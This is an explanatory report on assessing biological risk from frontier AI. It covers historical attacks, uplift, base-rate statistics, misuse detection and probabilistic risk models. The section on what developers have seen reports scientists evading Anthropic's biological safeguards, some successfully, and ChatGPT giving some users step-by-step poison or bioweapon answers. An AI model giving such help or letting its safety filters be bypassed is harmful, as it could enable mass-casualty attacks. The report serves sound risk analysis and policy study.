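# Biosecurity risk from frontier AI when the threat has no track record

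## What makes a biological threat hard to assess

Biosecurity is the work of keeping dangerous biological material, and the equipment and knowledge needed to produce it, from people who would use it to do harm. Since about 2023 the field has also had to consider frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most are large language models, and many can also act as agents that plan and carry out work on a computer. Biologists, AI developers and governments worry that such a model could help someone cause an outbreak they could not have caused alone, or help a specialist make something worse than anything past weapons programmes produced.

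A developer decides how tightly to restrict a model before releasing it, and a government decides what to require of laboratories and DNA suppliers before an attack of this kind has ever happened. There are no past cases from which to estimate a rate. Waiting for a first case would supply some data, but that case might be a pandemic. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, Axios, 2026) adds that guardrails are hard to build when nobody can be sure how some AI systems will act, and that autonomy makes this worse.

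Biosafety deals with accidents, such as a researcher pricking a finger through a glove, while biosecurity covers problems such as a colleague taking a vial home. WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) defines biosafety as the containment that prevents unintentional exposure and release, and biosecurity as the protection and control of biological materials, technology and information, including the skills and data for handling them. The two overlap in practice, since a good inventory and restricted access serve both. In debates about AI, biosecurity usually means preventing people from creating, acquiring or releasing harmful agents deliberately or without authorisation, which is the definition in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026).

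### The usual form of a risk estimate

For WHO, a risk combines the likelihood of an incident with the severity of its consequences. Where a person has to cause the incident, the likelihood has two parts of its own: some actor has to choose a tactic, and the tactic has to work. Analysts apply this to one threat pathway at a time, a threat pathway being the full chain from an actor's intent to harm, including knowledge, materials, production and release. The estimate is then a product of three numbers:

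expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds

In an invented example, an attack is attempted once every ten years, has a one in a hundred chance of success, and kills 10,000 people if it succeeds. The expected harm is 0.1 × 0.01 × 10,000, or ten deaths a year. If each figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the answer could lie anywhere from one death a century to 10,000 deaths a year. Those extremes require all three errors to fall the same way, but a tenfold error in just one figure changes the answer to one death a year or a hundred.

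The average also doesn't show how the deaths are spread over time. On these figures, ten deaths a year means one disaster in a thousand years and no deaths in the other years, so a decade without a disaster is almost no evidence that the estimate is right. The total risk is the sum of the risks from every pathway to harm, so an estimate of it leaves out any pathway the analyst has not thought of, however large the risk from it.

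### Why lists suit familiar threats

Much of existing biosecurity avoids this arithmetic by listing dangerous pathogens and toxins and controlling access to them. The Australia Group (2026), in which 42 countries and the European Union coordinate their export controls, maintains common lists that many non-members also use. Its *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) has a little over a hundred entries. It covers listed agents whether they are natural, modified or synthesised from scratch, as well as some of the genes that make them dangerous. In the United States, the Select Agent Program governs who may hold such agents. Laboratories keep inventories, staff pass a federal background check, and violations can bring up to ten years in prison.

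Controlling agents by list is sensible when people already know the agents are dangerous. A customs officer can apply a list without guessing at anyone's intentions. In 2010 a US expert committee, in the National Academies' *Committee Findings and Conclusions*, called the Select Agent rules "appropriately backwards-looking", reasoning that experience with an agent was the only reliable predictor of its hazard. Nobody could predict from a genome how an organism would behave in a host. A new agent becomes a candidate for the list only after scientists have named and studied it.

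Synthesis screening extends the method to manufacture. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA or RNA check each order and customer for signs of danger. The check matters because synthesis turns a sequence on a computer into a physical molecule. But as Chan and colleagues point out, conventional screening has relied heavily on similarity to sequences already known to be hazardous, so, like a list, it can catch known hazards but can miss unfamiliar ones.

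The 2010 committee openly acknowledged those blind spots. Novel agents fall outside the rules, and a malicious actor also knows what the rules cover. There is no clear biological boundary between a pathogen and a harmless microbe, and the National Academies recount a US advisory board's 2006 concern that natural variation and deliberate modification blur any list based on species names. The 2010 committee did not think an entirely novel engineered pathogen was plausible, reasoning that people cannot design what they cannot predict. That judgement is out of date because it came before the current biological AI models, which developers build to predict and design. WHO now suggests combining a national list with case-by-case review by committees inside research institutions, whose findings can prompt the national authority to revise the list.

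### Three ways for a threat to be new

A non-traditional threat is one whose agent, actor or method lies outside the record of past attacks and weapons programmes.

Official terms for new biological agents are almost twenty years old. A US presidential directive in the White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (2007) sorts agents into traditional, enhanced, emerging and advanced. An enhanced agent is a familiar one that someone has altered, and an emerging agent is a previously unrecognised pathogen, such as the virus behind SARS. Advanced agents are novel pathogens or other biological materials engineered to get past existing countermeasures or to cause worse disease. A mirror bacterium, a hypothetical cell built from mirror images of life's ordinary molecules, would be an extreme example of a new agent.

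A biological threat can be new because of who is behind it, even when the biological agent is well known. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), a report on a June 2025 roundtable of more than 50 experts, many risk frameworks assume that only a small set of well-resourced groups can do serious biological harm. A person with no laboratory training who relies on a language model for what a supervisor would normally teach does not fit that assumption. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, raises the further possibility that future AI agents will carry out parts of the work themselves, with little human involvement.

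The method can also be new. In 2018 the National Academies warned that synthetic biology might allow "novel or unexpected strategies to cause harm", and that approaches modelled on Cold War defences would not be enough. For example, a group could hand its planning to an AI agent and its bench work to a remote automated laboratory, so that no member acquires the hands-on skill that investigators might look for.

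A single case could be new in all three respects, but the categories are worth separating because each tends to make a different part of the estimate uncertain. A new agent makes the size of the harm hard to estimate. A new kind of actor makes past counts of attempts unreliable, and a new method makes the chance of success uncertain.

### Which AI systems, and what they change

"AI" covers several kinds of system here. A general language model works in ordinary language and can explain a paper, suggest why an experiment failed or write code. A biological AI model learns from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predicts or designs biological molecules. Many biological models are free to download, but using them well takes training, because the user has to know which one fits the task, prepare the inputs in the right format, often write scripts, and judge whether the output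 makes biological sense.

An AI agent can combine a language model with specialised biological tools. It takes a goal in plain language, picks the tools, runs them, and passes the output of one to the next. The Frontier Model Forum argues that the combination may have capabilities that do not show up when evaluators test either part alone. For this to happen, the language model doesn't need to know any new biology; it only has to operate tools that its user could not.

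AI could widen access, so that more people reach capabilities that already exist, or it could raise the ceiling of harm, which is the most that experts can do. The Federation of American Scientists calls these diffusion and amplification. A language model that helps a beginner through a standard technique widens access without raising the ceiling. A biological AI model raises the ceiling, though perhaps for very few people, if it helps a skilled team find a design they would never have found by trial and error. Agents blur the distinction, because a beginner with a capable agent might some day use tools that once only experts could use.

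In the estimate, wider access mostly adds attempts and improves the odds of people who would otherwise fail, while a higher ceiling on what experts can do mostly adds to the harm from a success. A trial can test whether an AI model helps beginners by comparing those who have one with those who do not, but it cannot show whether the best laboratory in the world has become more dangerous.

### Uplift and tacit knowledge

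The quantity that such a trial measures is uplift: how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the other tools they already have. The comparison is the important part. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. If 20 of 100 beginners complete a task with a search engine, and 30 of 100 complete it when they also have an AI model, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. (These figures are invented too.)

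How much uplift AI provides depends on who is using it. Chan and colleagues argue that a lone actor mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting and still has to do the physical work, while an organised group can pool skills and put the same information to practical use. Insiders are a separate problem because they may already have legitimate access and can get around checks on identity and authorisation. A state programme may gain relatively little because its specialists are already skilled, but given its staff and facilities, a small improvement could still matter more than a large one for an amateur.

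Amateurs are usually held back by a lack of tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Laboratory workers, for example, learn to see that a culture looks wrong before they can explain why. This is one reason a correct written answer from an AI model does not guarantee a working experiment. How firm a barrier tacit knowledge is remains in dispute, partly because an AI assistant that answers questions at each step might replace some of what a teacher passes on. The Federation of American Scientists cautions against assuming either that impressive output will turn into real-world capability or that today's bottlenecks will last.

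### Three kinds of ignorance

People who call the risk "uncertain" may mean different things. Some of the uncertainty is chance variation. The same experiment in the same practised hands can work one day and fail another, and one infected traveller may infect nobody while another infects dozens. Better research can establish how often each outcome occurs, but it cannot predict which will come next.

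Analysts may also lack knowledge about a pathway they have already described. For example, they may agree that a certain route would require a beginner to master a difficult technique, but not know what share of beginners could do so with an AI model's help. That share has a true value, and an experiment on a harmless stand-in could narrow the estimate. Progress is slow because, according to the Federation of American Scientists, biological data are patchy, results vary with the setting, and tacit knowledge is hard to measure. In principle, though, more time and money would reduce this kind of ignorance.

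Neither remedy works for pathways that nobody has listed. Such pathways are visible only in hindsight, as the 2010 National Academies committee's work illustrates. The committee set out three scenarios in which synthetic genomics might give a malicious actor a dangerous organism: modifying a known pathogen, combining parts of several, or designing one from scratch. All three concern what the organism is. None includes a chatbot that coaches a beginner through a failed experiment, and it would have been strange to include one in 2010. More precise numbers would not have helped the committee identify that possibility.

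Decision theorists use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the list of possible outcomes. Some parts of a biological threat pathway are well understood, so the term does not fit the whole subject. A single estimate can contain all three kinds of ignorance. If an analyst expresses them all as one percentage, readers cannot tell which part of the estimate further research could improve.

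### Why past frequencies are a poor guide

A natural starting point for estimating a risk is the base rate, meaning how often that kind of event has happened. An event that has never happened has an observed rate of zero, but its true rate may be higher. If events arrive at random at a constant rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. Sixty years without an event is therefore reasonable evidence against any rate above one in twenty years, but three years without one is evidence only against rates above about one a year. Capable AI models have not been around for much longer than three years.

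Even this modest inference assumes that the rate stays constant, which it may not if the adversary is intelligent. Unlike a flood, an attacker can study the defences and pick a tactic that they do not cover. Protecting one pathway well may push attackers towards another, so the record of past attacks partly reflects defences that no longer exist.

It is also unclear from the record why attacks have been rare. Few people may have wanted to cause a pandemic, or more may have wanted to but lacked the skill. Both explanations fit the low number of attacks, but they lead to different forecasts of how capable AI assistants would affect the risk. AI assistance would remove part of the obstacle if people lacked skill, but would change much less if hardly anyone wanted to cause a pandemic.

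AI models also change faster than researchers can study them. One participant at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable observed that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022. A study that finds little uplift from one model is evidence about that model, with the tools and safeguards it had at the time. By the time policymakers read the study, people may be using a successor that can run software and correct its own mistakes, or one that refuses requests its predecessor would have answered.

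## What past attacks and recorded misuse show

The modern record of biological attacks is a poor guide to this risk, but there is no better one, and it is short enough to review case by case. Over the past half-century, two attacks in the United States made people ill. A Japanese cult tried several times and, as far as anyone can tell, harmed nobody with biological agents. An accident at the largest known biological weapons programme killed people living nearby. Analysts have drawn confident but conflicting lessons from these few events.

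### Attacks and accidents since the 1970s

*How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts how members of the Rajneeshee religious commune in Oregon contaminated salad bars in ten restaurants with salmonella in 1984. The outbreak made 751 people ill and put 45 in hospital, but nobody died. The group hoped to win a county election by keeping other voters at home. People usually cite the case as proof that a small group with no weapons scientists can cause illness on a large scale, though the plotters included a trained nurse and the commune ran its own clinical laboratory. The outbreak was also far from an epidemic, since salmonella seldom kills healthy adults and a food-borne outbreak usually fades once people stop eating the food.

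Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese religious movement, had far more money and several trained scientists. From 1990 it tried to make and release botulinum toxin, and later anthrax, in and around Tokyo. Investigators have never linked any illness to these releases. The anthrax was a strain used in animal vaccines. In March 1995 the group attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical nerve agent. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* puts the toll at 14 dead and 50 severely injured, and thousands more sought treatment. Aum is the favourite example of people who think biological weapons are harder to make than they look.

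In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died, 17 others fell ill, and decontamination closed some government and postal buildings for months. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist working on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent them. He killed himself in 2008, before any trial, and a National Academies review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the letters show what one insider with specialist skill and legitimate access can do, but they are not much of a guide to what amateurs could do.

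The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The programme is evidence that a determined state can make biological weapons in quantity, and that doing so took a lot of labour at the time. The accident shows that a weapons programme can kill people even if the state never decides to use the weapons.

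### Too difficult, or too few people who want to

People who think technical difficulty explains the short list of past attacks start with Aum. Its chemical and biological projects had the same leader, money and wish to kill, which makes them close to a controlled comparison, and only the chemical project produced something lethal. The need for tacit knowledge would explain much of the difference, since living material varies from batch to batch. This explanation also fits the Soviet program, whose scientists needed whole institutes and years of practice.

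But this comparison covers only one organisation, and an unusual one. Aum was secretive and in a hurry, and a calmer group with the same skills might have noticed the mistakes. Aum also had trouble outside the laboratory. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that Aum never worked out where and how to release its sarin, and that this kept the death toll down. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness and evaluates biological risk, said in the same article that experts understand this operational side of an attack less well than production. An attacker may therefore face several different obstacles, and an AI model that removed one of them could leave the others in place.

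Those who think biological attacks are rare because few people have a motive point to the many trained people who have never attempted one. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer, and more people have advanced biological training today than 25 years ago. Yet no later biological attack in the United States has killed as many people as the 2001 anthrax letters. Manheim's explanation is that most people are busy and have no wish to commit terrorism.

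Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, puts rough numbers on the two factors in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). Righetti guesses that about one in five of some 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology could synthesise a virus, and that about 0.3 in a million of those would try in a given year. That gives 30,000 capable people and roughly one attempt every 110 years. The inputs are judgements, and the next section discusses the model they belong to, but they show how many people could have the skill even when almost no attacks are on record.

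The restraint of trained biologists may not carry over to other people. Someone with a doctorate has a career to lose and colleagues who might notice odd behaviour, but the people whom an AI model would newly equip may have neither. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, worries about this group, which he calls "malicious (but otherwise average) people" in an essay quoted by Transformer. Righetti instead assumes that the yearly rate of attempts among people with only a bachelor's degree in science or engineering is about a tenth of the rate among the biologists. Nobody has the data to decide between these two views.

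The explanations also depend on each other. Guns and explosives are easier to get and more reliable than biological weapons, so some of the apparent lack of interest in biology may be a sensible response to its difficulty, and would shrink if biology became easier. Righetti allows for this by doubling the rate of attempts among bachelor's graduates in a scenario where an AI model coaches both laboratory work and planning. Other reasons for avoiding biology would remain. An attacker cannot control whom a contagious disease infects, and it may harm the attacker's own family or cause. That probably deters groups with political goals more than it would deter a cult that looks forward to the end of the world.

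Both explanations are probably partly right, but there are too few cases to tell how much each contributes. Even if attempts have been rare mainly because hardly anyone wants to cause an epidemic, AI could make them more frequent by increasing the number of people able to cause one. If ten times as many people had the ability, and the same small fraction of them were willing, one attempt every 110 years would become one every 11.

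### How secrecy distorts the record

Health officials in Oregon at first blamed the 1984 outbreak on poor hygiene among restaurant workers. The real cause emerged about a year later, after the commune's leader accused his aides. Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Boris Yeltsin conceded in 1992 that the military was responsible, and American and Russian researchers then showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Aum's anthrax and botulinum releases became known only because the sarin attack led police to the group. In each case the authorities missed or misread the event at the time, and the truth emerged later through a confession or an unrelated investigation.

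Failed attempts are the easiest to miss, since they may leave no patients, and governments often keep foiled plots secret. Suppose, hypothetically, that there were four known attempts in 50 years, two of which made people ill, and that 16 more failed unnoticed. The success rate was then 10% of 20 attempts, not 50% of four. Missing those failures doesn't change an estimate of past harm, because two attempts succeeded either way, but it does change a forecast about AI. If AI assistance had turned half of the failures into successes, the visible record would imply one more successful attack, and the full record would imply nine.

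Successful attacks can also stay hidden if the disease was already circulating. In 1763 the British commander Jeffery Amherst proposed using blankets to infect Native Americans with smallpox. It is unclear how many of that year's deaths came from the plan and how many from other outbreaks, according to Transformer. Genetic sequencing would make such an attack harder to disguise today, but identifying where a strain came from would not show that somebody meant to release it.

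Secrecy can also inflate the record. In 2003 the US government told the world that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, but Iraq had none. Much of what outsiders believe about the Soviet programme comes from defectors, whose accounts are valuable but hard to check. An analyst who adds a margin for hidden attacks may be raising an estimate that should be lowered.

### Fifty years without a deliberate epidemic

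None of the modern attacks started an epidemic that spread from person to person. Suppose nobody has deliberately caused one in the past 50 years. If the chance of a deliberate epidemic is *p* each year, independent of other years, the chance of 50 years without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>50</sup>.

| True chance per year | Chance of no event in 50 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 0.3% | 86% |
| 1% | 61% |
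| 3% | 22% |
| 6% | 5% |

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 6% a year. At that rate, there would be only a 5% chance of a period this long without an event. The true rate could be any lower figure, including one so low that no government would plan for it.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate instead of a bound. It adds one imaginary year with an event and one without, so 0 out of 50 becomes 1 out of 52, or about 2% a year. The rule assumes, before looking at any data, that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, which few people would believe about epidemics. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 1% from the same 50 years, so with no events to count, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption.

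Whether the true rate is 0.3% or 3% a year matters a great deal to policymakers, because the first means an epidemic about every 330 years and the second about every 33. The lower rate would produce 50 quiet years, like those on record, 86% of the time, and the higher rate would do so 22% of the time. The record therefore favours the lower rate by about four to one, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put about 80% on the lower. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, since odds of 20 to one would need about 109 quiet years in total at a constant rate. Righetti puts the present chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker at 0.15% a year, with a range of 0.02% to 1.4%, and 50 quiet years are compatible with every value in that range.

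Even the count of zero depends on which events are included. In 1977 a strain of H1N1 influenza spread round the world. It was almost identical to strains from about 1950, although H1N1 had disappeared from people in 1957. Influenza viruses mutate constantly, so a strain that had been circulating for two decades would have looked different. Many scientists suspect that the 1977 strain came from a laboratory freezer, perhaps through a vaccine trial. The origin of COVID-19 remains in dispute. Many virologists favour a spillover from animals, while some intelligence agencies lean towards a laboratory accident. US intelligence agencies have judged that nobody developed the virus as a weapon.

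Counting the 1977 pandemic as an event raises Laplace's estimate from about 2% to 4% a year, with a 95% upper bound of roughly 9%. Counting COVID-19 as well raises the estimate to about 6% and the upper bound to roughly 12%. These would be rates of epidemics that people caused by any means, including accidents, rather than rates of attacks. An accident shows that a pathogen can get from a laboratory into the population, but it is no evidence of how many people would release one on purpose. An analyst could also widen the count to biological attacks that made anyone ill. The count would then rise from zero to at least two, but estimating the risk of a pandemic from attacks such as the salad bar poisonings would require many more assumptions.

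### What AI developers have seen

The record for AI models is even shorter. No public source documents a biological attack that AI made possible, and Transformer states that none has happened yet. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent acting by itself has started a weapons project, obtained biological materials or released a pathogen. So few years without an attack can rule out only very high attack rates.

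AI companies can see what people ask for before anything happens, which historians of terrorism mostly cannot. The most detailed account so far is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In its five biological cases, scientists used Anthropic's Claude models despite the company's limits on which countries may have access. Two cases involved planned research that could make a virus more dangerous. A third concerned how certain viruses evade the immune system, and the other two concerned the computational design of toxins and related molecules, largely for medical purposes. Anthropic also reports efforts to evade its biological safeguards, with mixed results. The safeguards blocked the initial requests in one of the two cases involving more dangerous viruses and limited the other to weaker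 models. They did not block the immune-evasion work, and they largely did not interfere with the toxin projects, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from obtaining known weapons. The company banned the accounts and withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

Anthropic calls the people involved "working scientists" and adds, "We do not assert that they intended harm." This caveat greatly limits what the cases can prove. Research into how a virus adapts to mammals can help health agencies recognise a dangerous natural strain, but the same results could help someone make one. Anthropic often could not tell from the conversations alone which purpose a project served.

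The amount of help also varied. In one of the virus cases, the scientist used some of Anthropic's weaker models over several weeks, and the company judged that they gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. In the immune-evasion case, a much stronger model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. That would save a scientist a lot of work, but Anthropic does not show that the model's help enabled an experiment the laboratory could not otherwise have done. Nobody could measure uplift from such logs without a comparison group.

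Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that people linked to states of concern are using its models for research that could serve weapons as well as medicine, not as signs of an imminent attack. The company cites Biopreparat to explain why it does not simply trust stated purposes. Most of the thousands of researchers there assumed that their work was basic or defensive science. This is a fair point, since a scientist can be sincere and still work for a programme with hidden aims. But it also makes the suspicion very hard to refute, because an innocent project and a well-disguised one could produce the same conversations.

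The five cases are also a selection, drawn from a report whose cases Anthropic describes as its most notable and novel. Outsiders cannot inspect the underlying records. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, which gives a better idea of typical traffic. It found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

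Later accounts have lost some of these distinctions. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports the caveat about intent, but it describes the five cases as evidence of what the models can do, a claim Anthropic had made about laboratory-style tests of its models instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, is more careful and reports only the circumvention and the caveat.

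The reported misuse at OpenAI involves much blunter requests. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, since the summer of 2025 hundreds of users have asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons or make poisons. Some received step-by-step answers that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of the same investigation, adds that the company did not alert the authorities and that people had asked Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok similar questions.

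The figure of "hundreds" combines requests about poisons with requests about pathogens, and people familiar with the exchanges told the Journal that it was unclear whether the requests were real efforts or tests of what the chatbots would answer. The figure is therefore not a count of would-be attackers. At least one request looks more serious. Mediafax reports that a user who asked how to make a poison also said something about killing their parents. That would be a matter for the police, but a threat against two people is poor evidence about pandemic risk.

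Each company also sees only its own part of what a user does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that malicious users typically combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different AI models at different stages. If biological misuse follows the same pattern, a question to one developer's model might look more suspicious, or less, alongside what the same person asked another's.

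### Why a flag is weak evidence

Developers find such users with automated detectors that flag suspicious conversations. If such users are rare enough, nearly all the conversations flagged by even an excellent detector will be false alarms.

Suppose that one user in 10 million is planning a biological attack. A detector flags 99% of such people, and it wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. Among 10 million users it will almost certainly catch the one attacker, and it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. A flag is therefore right about once in 10,000 times. (The one in 10 million is invented, since nobody knows the real figure.)

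A flag still raises the probability that a person is an attacker about a thousandfold, but only from one in 10 million to one in 10,000. Flags are therefore useful for deciding where to look, but their number is nearly useless for estimating how many attackers there are, because the detector would have produced practically the same number if the one attacker in the example had never existed.

Reducing false alarms would help far more than raising the detection rate, which would barely help because the detector already catches almost every attacker. If the detector wrongly flagged one innocent user in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, about one flag in 100 would be right. Human reviewers can filter out some of the false alarms. Reviewing the 10,000 flags in the example at ten minutes each would take one person about a working year.

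False alarms are a much bigger problem at the scale of a popular chatbot. Digi24's *Arme biologice și otrăvuri după rețeta ChatGPT*, another Romanian account of the Journal's investigation, puts ChatGPT's traffic at about 2.5 billion requests a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per request would mean 2.5 million false flags daily. Where a flag also blocks the answer, the mistakes mostly affect biologists and students, whose questions most resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company retrained the filter for one of its most capable models so that many fewer harmless biology requests would trigger it.

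Most of the transcripts flagged in one large review came from the developer's own teams or from deliberate testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic used an AI model to look for harmful biological content in about 133 million exchanges generated by some 50,000 contractors. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, and 378 came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations across the sample they read had possible harmful as well as beneficial uses.

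Anthropic's reviewers found no attackers among 50,000 people, but that does not show that malicious users are extremely rare. If one person in 10 million were malicious, a group of that size would contain no malicious people 99.5% of the time. The real rate could be hundreds of times higher, and the reviewers would still have had a fair chance of finding nobody. The calculation used for quiet years gives a 95% upper bound of about one in 17,000, assuming the review would have caught any attacker who was there.

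## Estimating the risk with models

With so few attacks to count, analysts estimate the chance of one by splitting an attack into steps and looking for evidence on each. Engineers developed this method, probabilistic risk assessment, for systems such as nuclear reactors. A particular reactor may never have melted down, but pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to measure the rate. The US government applied the method to bioterrorism in 2006, and researchers have since built smaller models of the same kind to estimate what AI might add to the risk.

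### How the multiplication works

An analyst first draws an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever an attack could go more than one way. The chance of reaching the end of a branch is the product of the chances at each point along it. In a hypothetical case, an attacker has a 50% chance of obtaining materials, a 20% chance of producing the agent, a 50% chance of escaping detection and a 40% chance of releasing the agent effectively. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance that the attack succeeds.

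Each figure has to be the chance of passing that stage for somebody who has already passed the earlier ones, and ignoring this can change the answer a lot. Suppose each of four stages would stop half of all attackers if all of them attempted it. If passing is pure luck, about 6% get through all four. But if half the attackers are competent and pass each stage 90% of the time, while the rest pass 10% of the time, 33% get through all four, because the people who reach the later stages are mostly the competent ones.

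Plain multiplication also assumes that the attacker must pass every stage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a different formula where the attacker has alternatives. If either of two independent routes would be enough, and their chances of success are *p* and *q*, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Two routes with a 30% chance each therefore give 51%, but an analyst who has thought of only one will enter 30%.

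Analysts usually enter a range for each input because they don't know its exact value. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value from each range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is given those ranges, but it does not reveal a missing stage or a range that is too narrow.

### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

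In April 2004 a presidential directive told the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years to guide spending on research and preparedness. According to the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, DHS completed the first assessment in January 2006 and published it that October. A contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, linked a large set of computer models to rank the risk of 28 agents, only one of which was engineered.

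Dozens of specialists in biological weapons estimated the probabilities that terrorists would choose a given target, choose a given agent, manage to acquire it, and so on. Disease simulations produced the casualty estimates. DHS intended the resulting ranking to guide national strategy and asked the Council to review the method.

The National Research Council's review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the assessment's results, and models far more detailed than the data could justify. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), by five members of the review committee, explains the criticisms. Despite these criticisms, the committee had called a biological attack arguably the most important homeland security challenge of the era, and its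 members wanted an assessment good enough to act on.

Their main complaint was that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions like equipment failures. Parnell and colleagues illustrate this with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have assigned small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its choosing aircraft. Multiplying these probabilities together, and then by the number of deaths, would have made the risk look insignificant.

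This argument is only half convincing. Any single detailed scenario is improbable, but a complete event tree accounts for this by adding up the probabilities of all the scenarios. However, al-Qaeda chose its plan with existing defences in mind, and a probability that experts fixed beforehand cannot reflect that choice.

The disease simulations needed inputs that nobody had measured for any agent on the list, and Parnell and colleagues say that the detail created an illusion of precision. Officials also found the assessment hard to use because they could not easily see its assumptions, try other scenarios or compare ways of reducing the risk, which it was meant to help them do.

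The committee proposed three replacements that reverse the usual procedure. The analyst enters the attackers' aims and resources, and the model returns the attack that would serve them best. In one version, the defender invests first, the attacker responds to those investments, and the defender then uses them to limit the damage. This accounts for attackers adapting to defences, but it requires the analyst to know what the attacker wants. That may be possible for an established group with a public programme, but much harder for an unknown individual.

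DHS replied that it valued the review and would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations". It also wrote a technical review of the Council's draft. Parnell and colleagues say that DHS refined the 2008 edition of the assessment, but not in ways that would have changed the committee's judgement. Defenders of expert probabilities pointed out that intelligence agencies watch terrorists continuously and are among the best available sources on what terrorists intend and can do.

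### Attackers who do their own research

Gerald Brown, a member of the committee, pursued the argument with the risk analyst Tony Cox in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They reject the claim that a probability about a terrorist is the same sort of thing as a probability about an earthquake, because an attacker may know or guess what the defender's analysts think.

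Suppose analysts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who understands the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The attacker picks the third. Making the ranking has therefore made it wrong, since the attacks at the top now have no chance of happening. A less confident attacker might instead copy whichever attack the analysts rated most likely to succeed, in which case any ranking would come true, even a random one.

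Keeping the assessment secret would prevent both of these problems, but not a third, which Brown and Cox illustrate with an example. An attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one plan and cut its deaths to 100,000, or split the budget and cut the deaths from either plan to 200,000. A conventional assessment predicts that the attacker will choose plan B, which implies that the defender should concentrate on B.

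That is right if the attacker has to choose without knowing whether B would work. But suppose the attacker can find out first. There is a 60% chance that B would work, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker uses A, which still has a 30% chance of working.

| Defence | Expected lives saved if the attacker chooses blind | Expected lives saved if the attacker can test B first |
|---|---|---|
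| Concentrate on B | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Split between A and B | 480,000 | 576,000 |

The better defence depends on what the attacker will be able to learn, which the usual formula leaves out. Testing plan B first also raises the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72%, although neither plan has become easier. An AI model that helped attackers check their plans in advance could therefore increase the risk without improving any plan, and assessing each plan separately would not reveal this.

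Asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know does not solve the problem either, and Brown and Cox argue that it may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the analysts do not. They would rather the defender identify the range of probabilities consistent with the evidence and choose a defence that performs acceptably across that whole range.

How far this criticism applies depends on the attacker. The attacker in the example compares options and changes plan when the evidence changes, as a state or a disciplined group might. Research on lone terrorists suggests that many are careless and make operational mistakes. A fixed probability may be an adequate description of somebody fixated on a single plan.

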